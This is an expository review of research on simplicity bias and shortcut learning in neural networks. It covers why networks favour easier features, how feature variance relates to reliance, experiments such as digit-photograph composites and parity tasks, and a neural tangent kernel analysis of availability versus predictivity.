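The basin measurements add little to the original finding because they show the same preference from different starting points. Ordinary training from random weights nearly always ends at a solution that uses colour. A large enough random push leaves any solution's weights close to random, so retraining should end at colour too. The mismatch between scale and shape also suggests that basin size doesn't fully explain the preference.

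The parameter counts are more useful because the researchers measured each cue separately, regardless of how it fared against the others. The counts match the order of preference exactly. This is decent evidence that simpler cues win, though it covers only four cues and one family of networks, and there are no such counts for the faces. It doesn't show that simpler cues win because they fill more of the parameter space, since gradient descent might favour them for some other reason, such as learning them faster.

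The two-input linear model from earlier shows how these explanations can differ. With inputs of sizes 3 and 1, every pair of weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the training data. Suppose we draw both weights from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, and keep only the pairs that fit. Their output on the conflict item averages 0.8, the same output that gradient descent from zero reaches, with a standard deviation of about 1.9σ. The larger feature decides the answer in about 66% of the pairs if σ is 1, and in about 92% if σ is 0.3. So most solutions favour the larger feature, but the size of that majority depends on which weights we count as likely. Gradient descent from zero always reaches a solution that favours the larger feature.

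### Evidence from other ways of finding solutions

A direct test would draw random weights until a network happened to fit the confounded set, then check which cue it used, but this quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that came close to this test on a toy problem. In that work, optimisers that don't use gradients also favoured the simple solution, which filled about a million times as much volume as the complex one. This supports the explanation much better than the basins do, at least for that problem.

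Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Neural Redshift* by changing the network. They found that random networks built from ReLUs, the standard units that replace negative values with zero, nearly always compute simple functions. With some other units, such as sine units, the functions become more complex as the weights grow, so they could adjust the complexity of a random network's functions by multiplying the input to each unit by a constant.

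They then trained such networks on handwritten digits next to a coloured band, where digit and colour both predicted the same number. With a small constant, the networks learned colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones. So not all neural networks prefer simple features, and the complexity of an untrained network's functions helps predict which feature it will use once trained. In this experiment, changing the supposed cause changed the preference, which Scimeca and colleagues' measurements could not show. But the experiment doesn't completely separate the two explanations, because the constant also rescales the gradients.

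The volume hypothesis, the claim that networks generalise well because good solutions fill more of the space, is still in dispute. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with random sampling on 30, 300 and 600 training images, using small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Gradient descent's advantage in accuracy on new images generally shrank as the training set grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contains proofs that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width. Both papers are about accuracy on new data, and neither tests which of two equally predictive features a network uses. But if the importance of volume varies with the network and the amount of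 data, its role in feature-level bias may well vary too.

Flatness looks like a weaker explanation than volume. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat valleys. Before each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the error and uses the gradient measured there. If networks favoured simple features because of flatness, this method should make them neglect harder features even more.

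Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found the opposite. On CelebA, where hair colour was the easier feature and gender the harder one, a probe's error on gender fell from 20.9% with ordinary training to 15.1% with sharpness-aware minimization. On inputs that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, error on the photograph fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the method slowing the learning of features that the network has already learned well, which lets it learn the others. The result makes it hard to attribute colour's success to a flat valley around the colour solution. It doesn't refute that explanation, because the probes measure decodability and researchers dispute how much of the method's success comes from flatness.

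### When a network has to report both features

In all these experiments, a network could label the training set well without using one of the features. Hermann and Lampinen also trained some networks to output both the easy feature and the XOR, with a separate output for each. Although these networks had to compute both, their activations closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone.

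Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) investigated why in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. In their basic experiment, the easy feature was a value that could be read directly from the input. The hard feature was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and after enough training the network computed both perfectly on new examples.

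For each feature, the researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's activations the feature explained:

R² = 1 − Σ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖² / Σ‖φ(x) − φ̄‖²

Here φ(x) is the network's list of activations for input x, φ̂(x) is the best linear prediction of that list from the feature's value alone, and φ̄ is the average of φ(x) over all inputs. R² is 1 when the predictions match the activations exactly.

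In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained much more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, particularly while the network was improving on the hard feature. A plot of the activations along the two directions in which they varied most showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no separation by the hard feature.

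Learning order explained part of the gap between the easy and hard features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. They suspected that the rest arose because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, which can spread the feature's variance over intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

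### Why a large share of variance is not proof of reliance

Each feature fully determines one of this network's two outputs, so the network does not mostly use the easy feature, even though those two clusters make it look that way.

An easy feature can account for most of the variance in a layer's activations without affecting the answer more than a hard one does, because the effect also depends on the weights applied to those activations. Suppose that one activation is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Variance grows with the square of the size, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance. If the next layer multiplies the easy activation by 1 and the hard one by 3, both contribute +3 or −3 to what follows.

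Lampinen and colleagues checked this by intervening in the network. For each feature, they calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. Doing this for the hard feature flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test item, and didn't change its answers about the easy one unless the intervention was extremely large. Flipping answers about the hard feature also took a smaller intervention than flipping answers about the easy one, as expected if the later weights amplify the hard feature.

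Discarding the low-variance directions can therefore remove information the network needs for the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

Variance is not a reliable measure of ease either. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, shape and texture together, all of them learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Colour accounted for the largest share of the variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape did in ResNets. Adding two irrelevant objects to each picture and using simpler two-way labels shifted the ResNets back towards colour and texture. In the networks trained on ones and zeros, combining some optimisers with dropout,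 which randomly switches off units during training, reversed the easy feature's usual advantage.

The share of variance can still affect what a later classifier learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of a network that already computed both features, using labels that each feature predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weakly predictive, but strongly favoured the easy one when both were highly predictive. The two-input linear model, which relies more on the larger input, gives reason to expect some such preference.

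## What a network ignores when the other feature is simpler

A network can base its decisions entirely on the easier feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images with a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class has a zero and a car, and every image in the other has a one and a truck. The digit and the photograph are therefore confounded in the 50,000 training images.

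The researchers trained four standard image networks and then scrambled one half of each test image at a time. To scramble the photographs, for example, they replaced each one with another drawn at random from either class and left the digit and label unchanged. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A value of 1.00 means the network's scores ranked every image of one class above every image of the other, and 0.50 is about what random scores would give.

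| Network | Nothing scrambled | Photographs scrambled | Digits scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Scrambling the photographs didn't change the results, and even the raw scores stayed essentially the same, so the network was as confident about a one above a car as about a one above a truck. GoogLeNet could learn the photographs, reaching 95.4% accuracy when it had only the cars and trucks to use. Two other versions of the dataset, with different digits or different objects, gave the same result.

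### Counting the pieces of a decision boundary

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. Suppose a feature is a single number. If one class lies to the left of zero and the other to the right, one cut separates them, and the feature is linear. If one class lies around zero and the other lies on both sides of that class, separating them takes two cuts. The researchers call this feature a 3-slab because the classes alternate in three blocks along the line. A 5-slab takes four cuts and a 7-slab takes six.

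Counting these cuts doesn't require training a network, so the definition avoids the circularity of inferring ease from the outcome of training. The researchers tested it on synthetic data with 50 inputs, of which one was linear and 49 were 5-slabs. Each input predicted the label perfectly by itself. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear input alone. When the researchers removed that input, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Even with 249 slabs available, networks relied on the linear input instead.

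They also proved this result for a network with one hidden layer trained on a linear input and a 3-slab. The linear input's weights end up larger than the slab's by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. This happens because the slab input has no correlation with the label for the first gradient steps to pick up. In the version they analysed, it is 0 for one class and +1 or −1, equally often, for the other, so it averages zero in both. The linear input always equals the label, so the first steps move its weights strongly in the right direction.

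The definition is harder to apply to pictures. A straight boundary separates zeros from ones, but Shah and colleagues give no count for the photographs and treat them as the counterpart of the slabs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that researchers turned to partly artificial images like these because they had no general definition of a feature. The digit is very likely simpler than the photograph, but how much simpler is unknown.

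### Larger models, ensembles and adversarial training

On the synthetic data, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on the linear input as exclusively as one with 100. Changing the optimiser, the type of unit, the scale of the random starting weights or the amount of regularisation made no difference either.

In tests limited to synthetic data, Shah and colleagues found that combining several networks helped only when no feature was simpler than the rest. When every input was a 5-slab, networks with different random starting weights came to rely on different inputs, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy from roughly 75% to about 95%. They then trained networks on 7-slabs plus one noisy linear input that could give at most 75% accuracy. Every network relied on the linear input and made the same mistakes, so the ensemble stayed at 75%.

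Shah and colleagues report that networks still ignored the photographs after adversarial training, which seems a more promising remedy. This method trains a network on inputs altered slightly in whatever way raises its error most, so a network that uses several features should have an advantage. On the digit-and-photograph images, it raised accuracy on altered inputs from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. The table behind the claim about the photographs, however, lists accuracies of about 50% with the photographs scrambled, which would mean that the networks depended on them. Since this contradicts the text and all the other results, the column probably shows accuracy with the digits scrambled.

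In the synthetic version of the experiment, which is clearer, the data had ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. The 7-slabs had wider gaps between the classes, which made them harder to disturb. Networks resisted small alterations by combining several 5-slabs, but still did not use the 7-slabs. When the alterations were so large that only a network using both kinds could resist them, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

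Only changing the initial weights made much difference. The researchers first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then replaced one slab that it didn't use with a linear input and continued training. The network kept some of its reliance on the slabs but also began to use the linear input. This blocking effect is weaker than the one in the two-input linear model, probably because some error remained. When the researchers mixed the trained weights half and half with random ones, the network came to rely entirely on the linear input.

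### Retraining only the last layer

Scrambling the photographs measures reliance but not decodability. Kirichenko and colleagues measured both with a ResNet-20 and three versions of the joined images. The top half, the distractor, was always a zero or a one. The bottom half, the target, was a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck in the three versions. The target always predicted the label, while the distractor did so in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

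With 100% agreement, accuracy on the worst combination of top and bottom was 0%, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, as in their coloured-digit experiment, using balanced images in which the top digit no longer predicted the class. This gave high accuracy for the sevens and nines and for the clothes, even when the original training set had 100% agreement. For cars and trucks, accuracy was high only if the original training set contained some exceptions; with 99% agreement, it was almost as high as that of a network trained on the photographs alone.

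Blacking out the top digit is a simpler way to test whether the network has learned the target, but it can mislead. A black square looks more like a one than a zero, because a one has fewer white pixels, so the network may still be classifying by the top half even when it is blank. The new last layer avoids this problem because it works on complete images.

Shah and colleagues' finding still holds for the case they tested, but these results show that the clear failure occurs only when the distractor predicts every label and is far simpler than the other feature.

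Retraining the last layer is also a remedy if balanced examples are available. The figures below are accuracies, in per cent, on the combination of target and distractor that the network classifies least accurately. In the CelebA task, hair colour is the target and sex is the distractor.

| Training set | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds without exceptions | 31.9 | 89.9 |
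| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| CelebA without blond men | 21.7 | 89.0 |

The second row looks like a counterexample, because the rest of the network trained only on pictures where bird and background agreed. The likely explanation is earlier training on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained from random weights on the small Waterbirds set, the method did much worse. On the far larger CelebA, it did well with or without ImageNet training. But that training can't be the whole explanation, since a new last layer on an ImageNet network without fine-tuning also did poorly.

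### Blocking the directions that a network used first

Retraining the last layer requires images in which the digit and the photograph indicate different classes. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) made a network use the photographs with only the confounded training set.

The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix of weights as a sum of simple parts:

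W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input, vᵢ, and passes on a signal in the direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. Yunis trained a four-layer network normally, took the three strongest input patterns in each layer, and started again with new random weights. This time, every update had those patterns removed:

∇W → ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

Here ∇W is the gradient, I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the blocked patterns. At the end of each round, three more patterns per layer were blocked.

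In the first round, the two strongest patterns in the first layer were digit detectors, with little signal in the photograph half. Swapping the test digits for those of the other class caused nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. Over later rounds, the networks used finer and finer details of the digits, then began to use the photographs too. Swapping the photographs eventually caused more than 60% error. Two comparison methods did not have this effect. One treated all the weights as a single list instead of as matrices, and the other used Muon, an optimiser that gives more weight to the weaker directions in each update.

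So the same kind of network, trained on the same images, can learn to use the photographs once the digits are hard enough to read. Shah and colleagues had already shown something similar by removing the simple feature, but their approach, unlike Yunis's, required knowing which feature to remove. Someone still has to choose which round's network to keep, and the confounded training set can't be used to make that choice. Error on ordinary validation images rose in the later rounds, so choosing the most accurate network would mean choosing one that relies on the digits.

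It is less clear how much the later networks had learned about the photographs. A probe trained on the networks' middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for five early networks and 69.3% for five late ones, but the late figure has a spread of 3.9 points, nearly as large as the 4.2-point difference. The method also failed to scale to a harder image task, where groups of larger networks trained this way reached 30.4% accuracy and groups of ordinary networks reached 29.8%. Yunis suggests that the larger networks met the constraint by rearranging the same information.

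### Parity as a control on difficulty

To learn how the effect depends on the simplicity gap, researchers need features whose difficulty they can adjust in small steps, such as parity. In a parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the label is 1 if the sum of a hidden subset of those bits is odd and 0 if it is even.

Take four bits, and let the hidden subset be bits 1 and 3. Someone who knows that the subset has two members can find it by elimination, starting from six possible pairs:

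| Input | Label | Pairs that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 and 3, 1 and 4 |
| 0010 | 1 | 1 and 3 |

Three examples are enough to identify the subset by crossing off candidates, but gradient descent doesn't work that way. It follows correlations, and no single bit correlates with the label. Of the eight possible inputs in which bit 1 is 1, four have a 0 in bit 3 and four have a 1, so the label is 1 exactly half the time. Hermann and Lampinen used this XOR as the feature competing with an easy one. In a parity of three bits, even knowing two of them doesn't help predict the label, and the same is true of any incomplete part of the subset in a larger parity.

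Adding bits therefore makes the task harder in a controlled way. If the hidden subset contains half the bits, a 10-bit string has 252 possible hidden subsets and a 20-bit string has 184,756.

### How an easy distractor slows learning of the target

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained a small network on data with two parities, computed on separate sets of bits. The target was a parity of c bits that always gave the correct label. The distractor was a parity of fewer bits, s, that agreed with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The researchers measured how long the network took to reach 97.5% accuracy on data in which the distractor was useless. The network received new examples throughout training, so it could not run short of data.

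Simpler distractors generally caused longer delays, but a distractor almost as complex as the target still slowed learning noticeably. Raising λ made little difference up to about 0.8, after which the delay grew quickly. Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the target perfectly. With a limited training set, the delay led to lower final accuracy.

Writing bits as +1 and −1 simplifies the mathematics, because a parity is then the product of its bits. A neuron whose starting weights are all 1 switches on when most of its input bits are +1, so it takes a majority vote. The first gradient on the weight of bit j depends on the label times bit j, averaged over the inputs that switch the neuron on. That product contains c − 1 bits if bit j belongs to the target, because bit j cancels, and c + 1 bits if it doesn't.

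Let ξₖ be the correlation between the majority vote over all n bits and the product of k of them. Qiu and colleagues calculate how far the gradient on each feature's bits stands out from the gradient on irrelevant bits. Apart from the sign, the gaps are

target: ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

distractor: (λ − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})

ξₖ shrinks quickly in magnitude as k grows, so a parity of fewer bits has a much larger gap. With 21 bits, ξ₁ is 0.176, ξ₃ is −0.0093 and ξ₅ is 0.0016. A four-bit target has a gap of about 0.0055 in magnitude. A two-bit distractor that agrees with the label 90% of the time has a gap of 0.074, nearly fourteen times as large, although it predicts the label less well than the target does. If the distractor also had four bits, its gap would be only 0.0044, smaller than the target's.

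This explains why the network learns the distractor first, but not why the delay grows so sharply above 0.8. In the example with 21 bits, the two-bit distractor already has the larger gap once λ passes 0.53. A second result from the same paper fits the experiment better. Once part of the network has learned the distractor as well as possible, it gives the distractor's answer with confidence λ. Agreeing examples make up a share λ of the data, and each has a remaining error of 1 − λ. Disagreeing examples make up a share 1 − λ, and each has a remaining error of λ. Each group thus contributes λ(1 − λ) to the signal for learning the target, for a total of 2λ(1 − λ). With an uninformative distractor, the total would be ½. The distractor therefore multiplies the target's gradient by

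4λ(1 − λ)

| Share of examples in which distractor and label agree | Remaining gradient for the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last two rows suggest why a few exceptions mattered so much for the cars and trucks. At 99% agreement, the target's gradient is weak, but enough training can make up for that. At 100%, the gradient disappears as the probability the network assigns to the distractor's answer approaches 1. The calculation assumes the network has learned the distractor fully and the target not at all. When the simplicity gap is smaller, the network can learn something about the target before the gradient disappears, which may be why the coats and dresses remained decodable.

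Qiu and colleagues also found how retraining the last layer works. In their networks, some neurons had large weights on the distractor's bits and others on the target's bits, with little overlap. Before retraining, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for the target neurons and 0.97 for the distractor neurons. Retraining on balanced data reduced these averages to 0.57 and 0.01, which almost disconnected the distractor neurons from the output. The distractor stayed in the network even after the network had learned the target, especially when λ was high.

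Retraining the last layer can't always undo the delay, though. In a harder version of the joined images, the target was cat or dog and the distractor was truck or car, and the two agreed 95% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original network with a new last layer scored 0.55 on the target, while a network trained on balanced data from the start scored 0.70, so the original network had evidently learned the target less well.

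Networks do not always learn the distractor first. Qiu and colleagues also tried staircase functions, which add up products of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on, so that learning the short products helps with the long ones. Networks learned a staircase target and a simpler staircase distractor at the same time. This is a problem for a popular group of remedies that stop training early, treat the network's mistakes as exceptions to the distractor, and give those examples more weight. On the staircase data, the early mistakes were a poor guide to the real exceptions, and giving them more weight did not improve accuracy on the worst combination.

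### Transformers trained on noisy inputs

A network can also learn a simple rule instead of the correct one because noise in the training data hides the correct rule's advantage. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which each bit had a fixed chance of flipping after the label was set. They then used strings without flipped bits to test whether the transformers had learned the original rule.

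For a parity of 4 bits out of 20, transformers learned the original rule in a larger share of runs than LSTMs. On majority votes over an odd number of bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest noise levels. On random functions of a few bits, however, transformers typically failed, although their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

A function of three bits shows how both can be true. Suppose the label is 1 only for 111, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. When the noisy string is 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best guess is therefore 0, as it is for every other string. A model that always answers 0 makes the best possible predictions on noisy data but gets 111 wrong on clean data. If the label is instead the parity of the three bits, it stays the same when an even number of bits flip, which happens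 56% of the time. The parity of the noisy string is therefore still the best guess, so the original rule is best on both noisy and clean data.

Peters and colleagues measure a function's complexity by its sensitivity, which is the probability that flipping a bit changes the answer, summed over all the bits. The parity of three bits has a sensitivity of 3, the function that picks out 111 has 0.75, and a constant has 0. They found that for random functions, the best rule for noisy strings was often less sensitive than the original rule and rarely more sensitive. Earlier work had shown that transformers prefer functions with low sensitivity, which biases them towards the wrong rule when that rule is the less sensitive one.

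This makes parity a misleading test of learning from noisy inputs. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, yet noise doesn't make any simpler rule a better guess. Bias only partly explains the failure on random functions, since even a learner with no preference for simplicity would have little reason to choose the original rule if another predicted the noisy data better.

Peters and colleagues tested the role of the bias more directly with a task in which a wrong rule was about as accurate as the right one on noisy data. Transformers settled on the wrong rule, but not when the researchers added a penalty for high sensitivity. This is a little puzzling, because such a penalty should favour simple rules even more.

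### When more examples lower accuracy

The architecture may also affect how hard a complex feature is to learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which are plain feedforward networks, on parities that used half the bits in a string. String length determined the feature's availability, and flipping some of the labels determined its predictivity. Transformers were less affected by the flipped labels than multilayer perceptrons were, but they had trouble with long parities, even with plenty of data. Multilayer perceptrons improved steadily on the long parities as the training set grew.

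The two networks differed in more than architecture. Paren did not match their sizes, and at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It also had a lower learning rate and several forms of regularisation that the perceptron lacked. Paren chose the sizes so that parities of similar length would be neither trivial nor impossible for both networks, and argues that no single way of matching them would be fair. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison can't show whether the architecture caused the difference in results.

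Paren's most surprising result is that, with the number of training steps fixed at 10,000, a larger set of distinct examples could lower a transformer's final accuracy, even though there was only one feature to learn and no noise. Each step used 256 examples, so the transformer saw each example about 320 times with a training set of 8,000, but would see each one only about 11 times with a set of 240,000. Training a wider transformer on the larger set for twice as many steps still gave worse results than using the small set.

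The transformer was learning more slowly, and training ended before it found the hidden subset. Overfitting wasn't the cause, because accuracy on the training examples stayed low too. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the training set, so that each example still appeared 320 times, the transformer could learn longer parities from the larger sets. But while it had only partly learned a parity, it still progressed more slowly than on a small set.

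How easily a network learns a feature can depend on how often the examples repeat, as well as on the feature and the network. This effect differs from the compression account of data size, in which a larger training set makes a complex but accurate rule more worthwhile. Both effects could occur at once, so an experiment that adds data but not training time might make a complex target look harder to learn than it is.

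## When an easier but less reliable feature wins

Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment showed that a network can rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one. The experiment couldn't measure how much easier a feature must be for this to happen, because an XOR and a weighted sum are different kinds of feature. Hermann and colleagues built datasets that let them adjust each feature's predictivity and availability separately, and compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

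### How the data and the score work

Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers, z_s for the distractor and z_c for the target. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones. The sign of the number matches the label with probability

predictivity = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2))

Predictivity is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. In the main experiments, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so when one is unusually high, the other tends to be too.

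The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives 100 inputs, which are the sum

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α is the feature's amplification. Raising α_s increases the distractor's share of the input, much as a background can take up more of a picture. The second way to change availability is nesting, which passes one feature's part of the sum through a stack of random network layers. The output still determines the feature's value, but the classifier has to undo the layers to find it. Neither amplification nor nesting affects how well the feature predicts the label.

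After training, the researchers presented the network with a grid of 900 test points covering combinations of z_s and z_c. With the network's answers ŷ coded as +1 or −1, the score is

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

Reliance is +1 for a classifier that always follows the distractor and −1 for one that always follows the target. If a classifier is right whenever the two features agree, its reliance equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of conflict items on which it follows the distractor.

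Some reliance on the distractor is justified, because a second imperfect clue can help. The researchers therefore subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Suppose the target has a predictivity of 90% and the distractor 85%. The optimal classifier gives the target about 2.5 times the distractor's weight and is right 90.7% of the time, barely better than using the target alone. On the grid, it follows the distractor on about 16% of conflict items, mostly where the distractor's value is extreme and the target's is near zero. The optimal classifier's reliance is −0.67. A classifier that ignored the distractor would have a shortcut bias of −0.33, so a bias of zero means using the distractor as much as the optimal classifier does.

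### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 3,200 examples, with the target's predictivity fixed at 0.9. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they were biased towards the distractor even when it was less predictive than the target.

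In the researchers' illustrated example, the network had a shortcut bias of 0.53, which means it followed the distractor on about 27 percentage points more of the conflict items than the optimal classifier did, assuming that both were right whenever the features agreed. The distractor could still have decided fewer than half of the conflicts. If its predictivity was 85%, the network would have followed it on about 43% of them, compared with 16% for the optimal classifier. When the two features have equal predictivity, the optimal classifier favours neither, so any positive bias means that the network favours the distractor.

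The experiments often used extreme amplification. When the distractor was 64 times as large as the target and had a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. When the two features were equally predictive and the distractor was 32 times as large, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than otherwise identical networks with linear units. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. As expected, when amplification was equal, networks favoured a feature they received directly over one nested under random layers.

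The amount of data may also matter. In Paren's experiments with two parities, both architectures used the better feature in every case once they had at least 80,000 training examples.

### Size in pictures

Making a feature cover more pixels in a picture is similar to amplifying it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained ResNet-18 on classes that each combined two simple features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, then tested it on pictures that mixed features from different classes. The network tended to choose the class whose feature covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. Varying a feature's hue from picture to picture made the network less likely to rely on that feature.

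Hermann and colleagues used their two numbers to set the colours of a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The distractor circle ranged from 400 pixels to five times that size, and ResNet-18's bias towards it grew with its area. When the circle was four times its smallest size, the network was biased towards it even if the square's colour was the better predictor. This is a cleaner comparison than a background against a bird, because both features are colours and the shapes differ mainly in area.

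They then tested photographs, using a version of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and varying how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch became more accurate on pictures where bird and background agreed and less accurate on those where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than an optimal classifier would show. The same happened with photographs of celebrities when the target was the label "attractive" and the distractor was a smile.

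On its own, this excess is only circular evidence that the distractors are more available. A network that learns from 1,200 pictures may also be bad at recognising birds.

Changing the background directly is better evidence. The researchers shrank it, removed its colour, blanked out patches, blurred fine detail and added noise. The networks then generally relied more on the bird, as did a ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet weights and a new last layer. Some of these changes may also have made the background less predictive, since heavy noise can make it impossible to tell a lake from a forest. Removing the colour is less likely to have had this effect.

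### Why linear models are nearly unbiased here

Hermann and colleagues' linear models had little bias, even when one feature was many times larger than the other. Their features sometimes disagreed, so a single set of weights fitted the data best, unlike in the two-input model. A distractor 64 times as large gets a weight 64 times smaller, which cancels out the difference in size.

With perfect confounding, no single set of weights is best. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, write the best weights for squared error as

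w = H⁻¹c

where H contains the average product of each pair of inputs, and c the average product of each input with the label. For two inputs of sizes 3 and 1 that always agree, the rows of H are (9, 3) and (3, 1). Its determinant is 9 × 1 − 3 × 3 = 0, so H has no inverse and the formula gives no answer.

Two conditions limit this result. The cancellation applies only once training has finished. Gradient descent adjusts the weight on a large input faster, so a linear model that stops early can still rely on that input. The argument also assumes squared error, which Hermann and colleagues used. Many classifiers instead train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, cross-entropy pushes it towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and the width of that gap depends on the size of each input.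 Paren cites earlier work showing that this can stop a linear model from using the label even when the label is one of the inputs.

### The neural tangent kernel

For the nonlinear case, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes a network's output on another. Suppose the output for input z is too low. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction ∇f(z), which raises it. The same move changes the output for another input x in proportion to

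k(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z)

For a linear model, the gradient is the input, so k(x, z) is x · z. In most networks, the kernel changes as the weights change. But in a wider network each weight needs to change less, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so we can calculate what the network will learn.

They do so by looking for patterns of outputs that the kernel only rescales. Such a pattern φ is an eigenfunction, and the factor λ that rescales it is its eigenvalue:

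λφ(x) = average of k(x, z)φ(z) over the training inputs z

The error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is time, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. In the two-input model with sizes 3 and 1, the kernel is 10 for two examples of the same class and −10 for two of different classes. It multiplies the correct pattern, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, by 10, which is 3² + 1², the sum of the two features' saliences.

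Hermann and colleagues worked out the patterns for a network with one hidden layer. With linear units, only one pattern has a nonzero eigenvalue, and it is a weighted sum of the inputs. With ReLU units, a second pattern also has a nonzero eigenvalue, and it takes the same value for x and −x.

To measure how much the network depends on each feature, they multiplied the feature's availability by a factor b close to 1, kept the patterns fixed, and calculated how the mix of patterns changed. A linear network has only one pattern, so there is no mix to change and its sensitivity to both features is zero. A ReLU network does have a mix, but the effect is subtle. The first eight derivatives with respect to b are the same for both features. The ninth differs by

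5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

where a is a feature's availability and μ sets its predictivity. The direction of the bias is therefore the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative sign a bias towards the less available one. For example, let μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and a₂ = 1, so that the second feature is the better predictor:

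| a₁ | First bracket | Second bracket | Product | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.75 | −0.5 | 1.875 | Second, which is also more available |
| 1.5 | −1.75 | 0.5 | −0.875 | Second, although less available |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | First, although less predictive |

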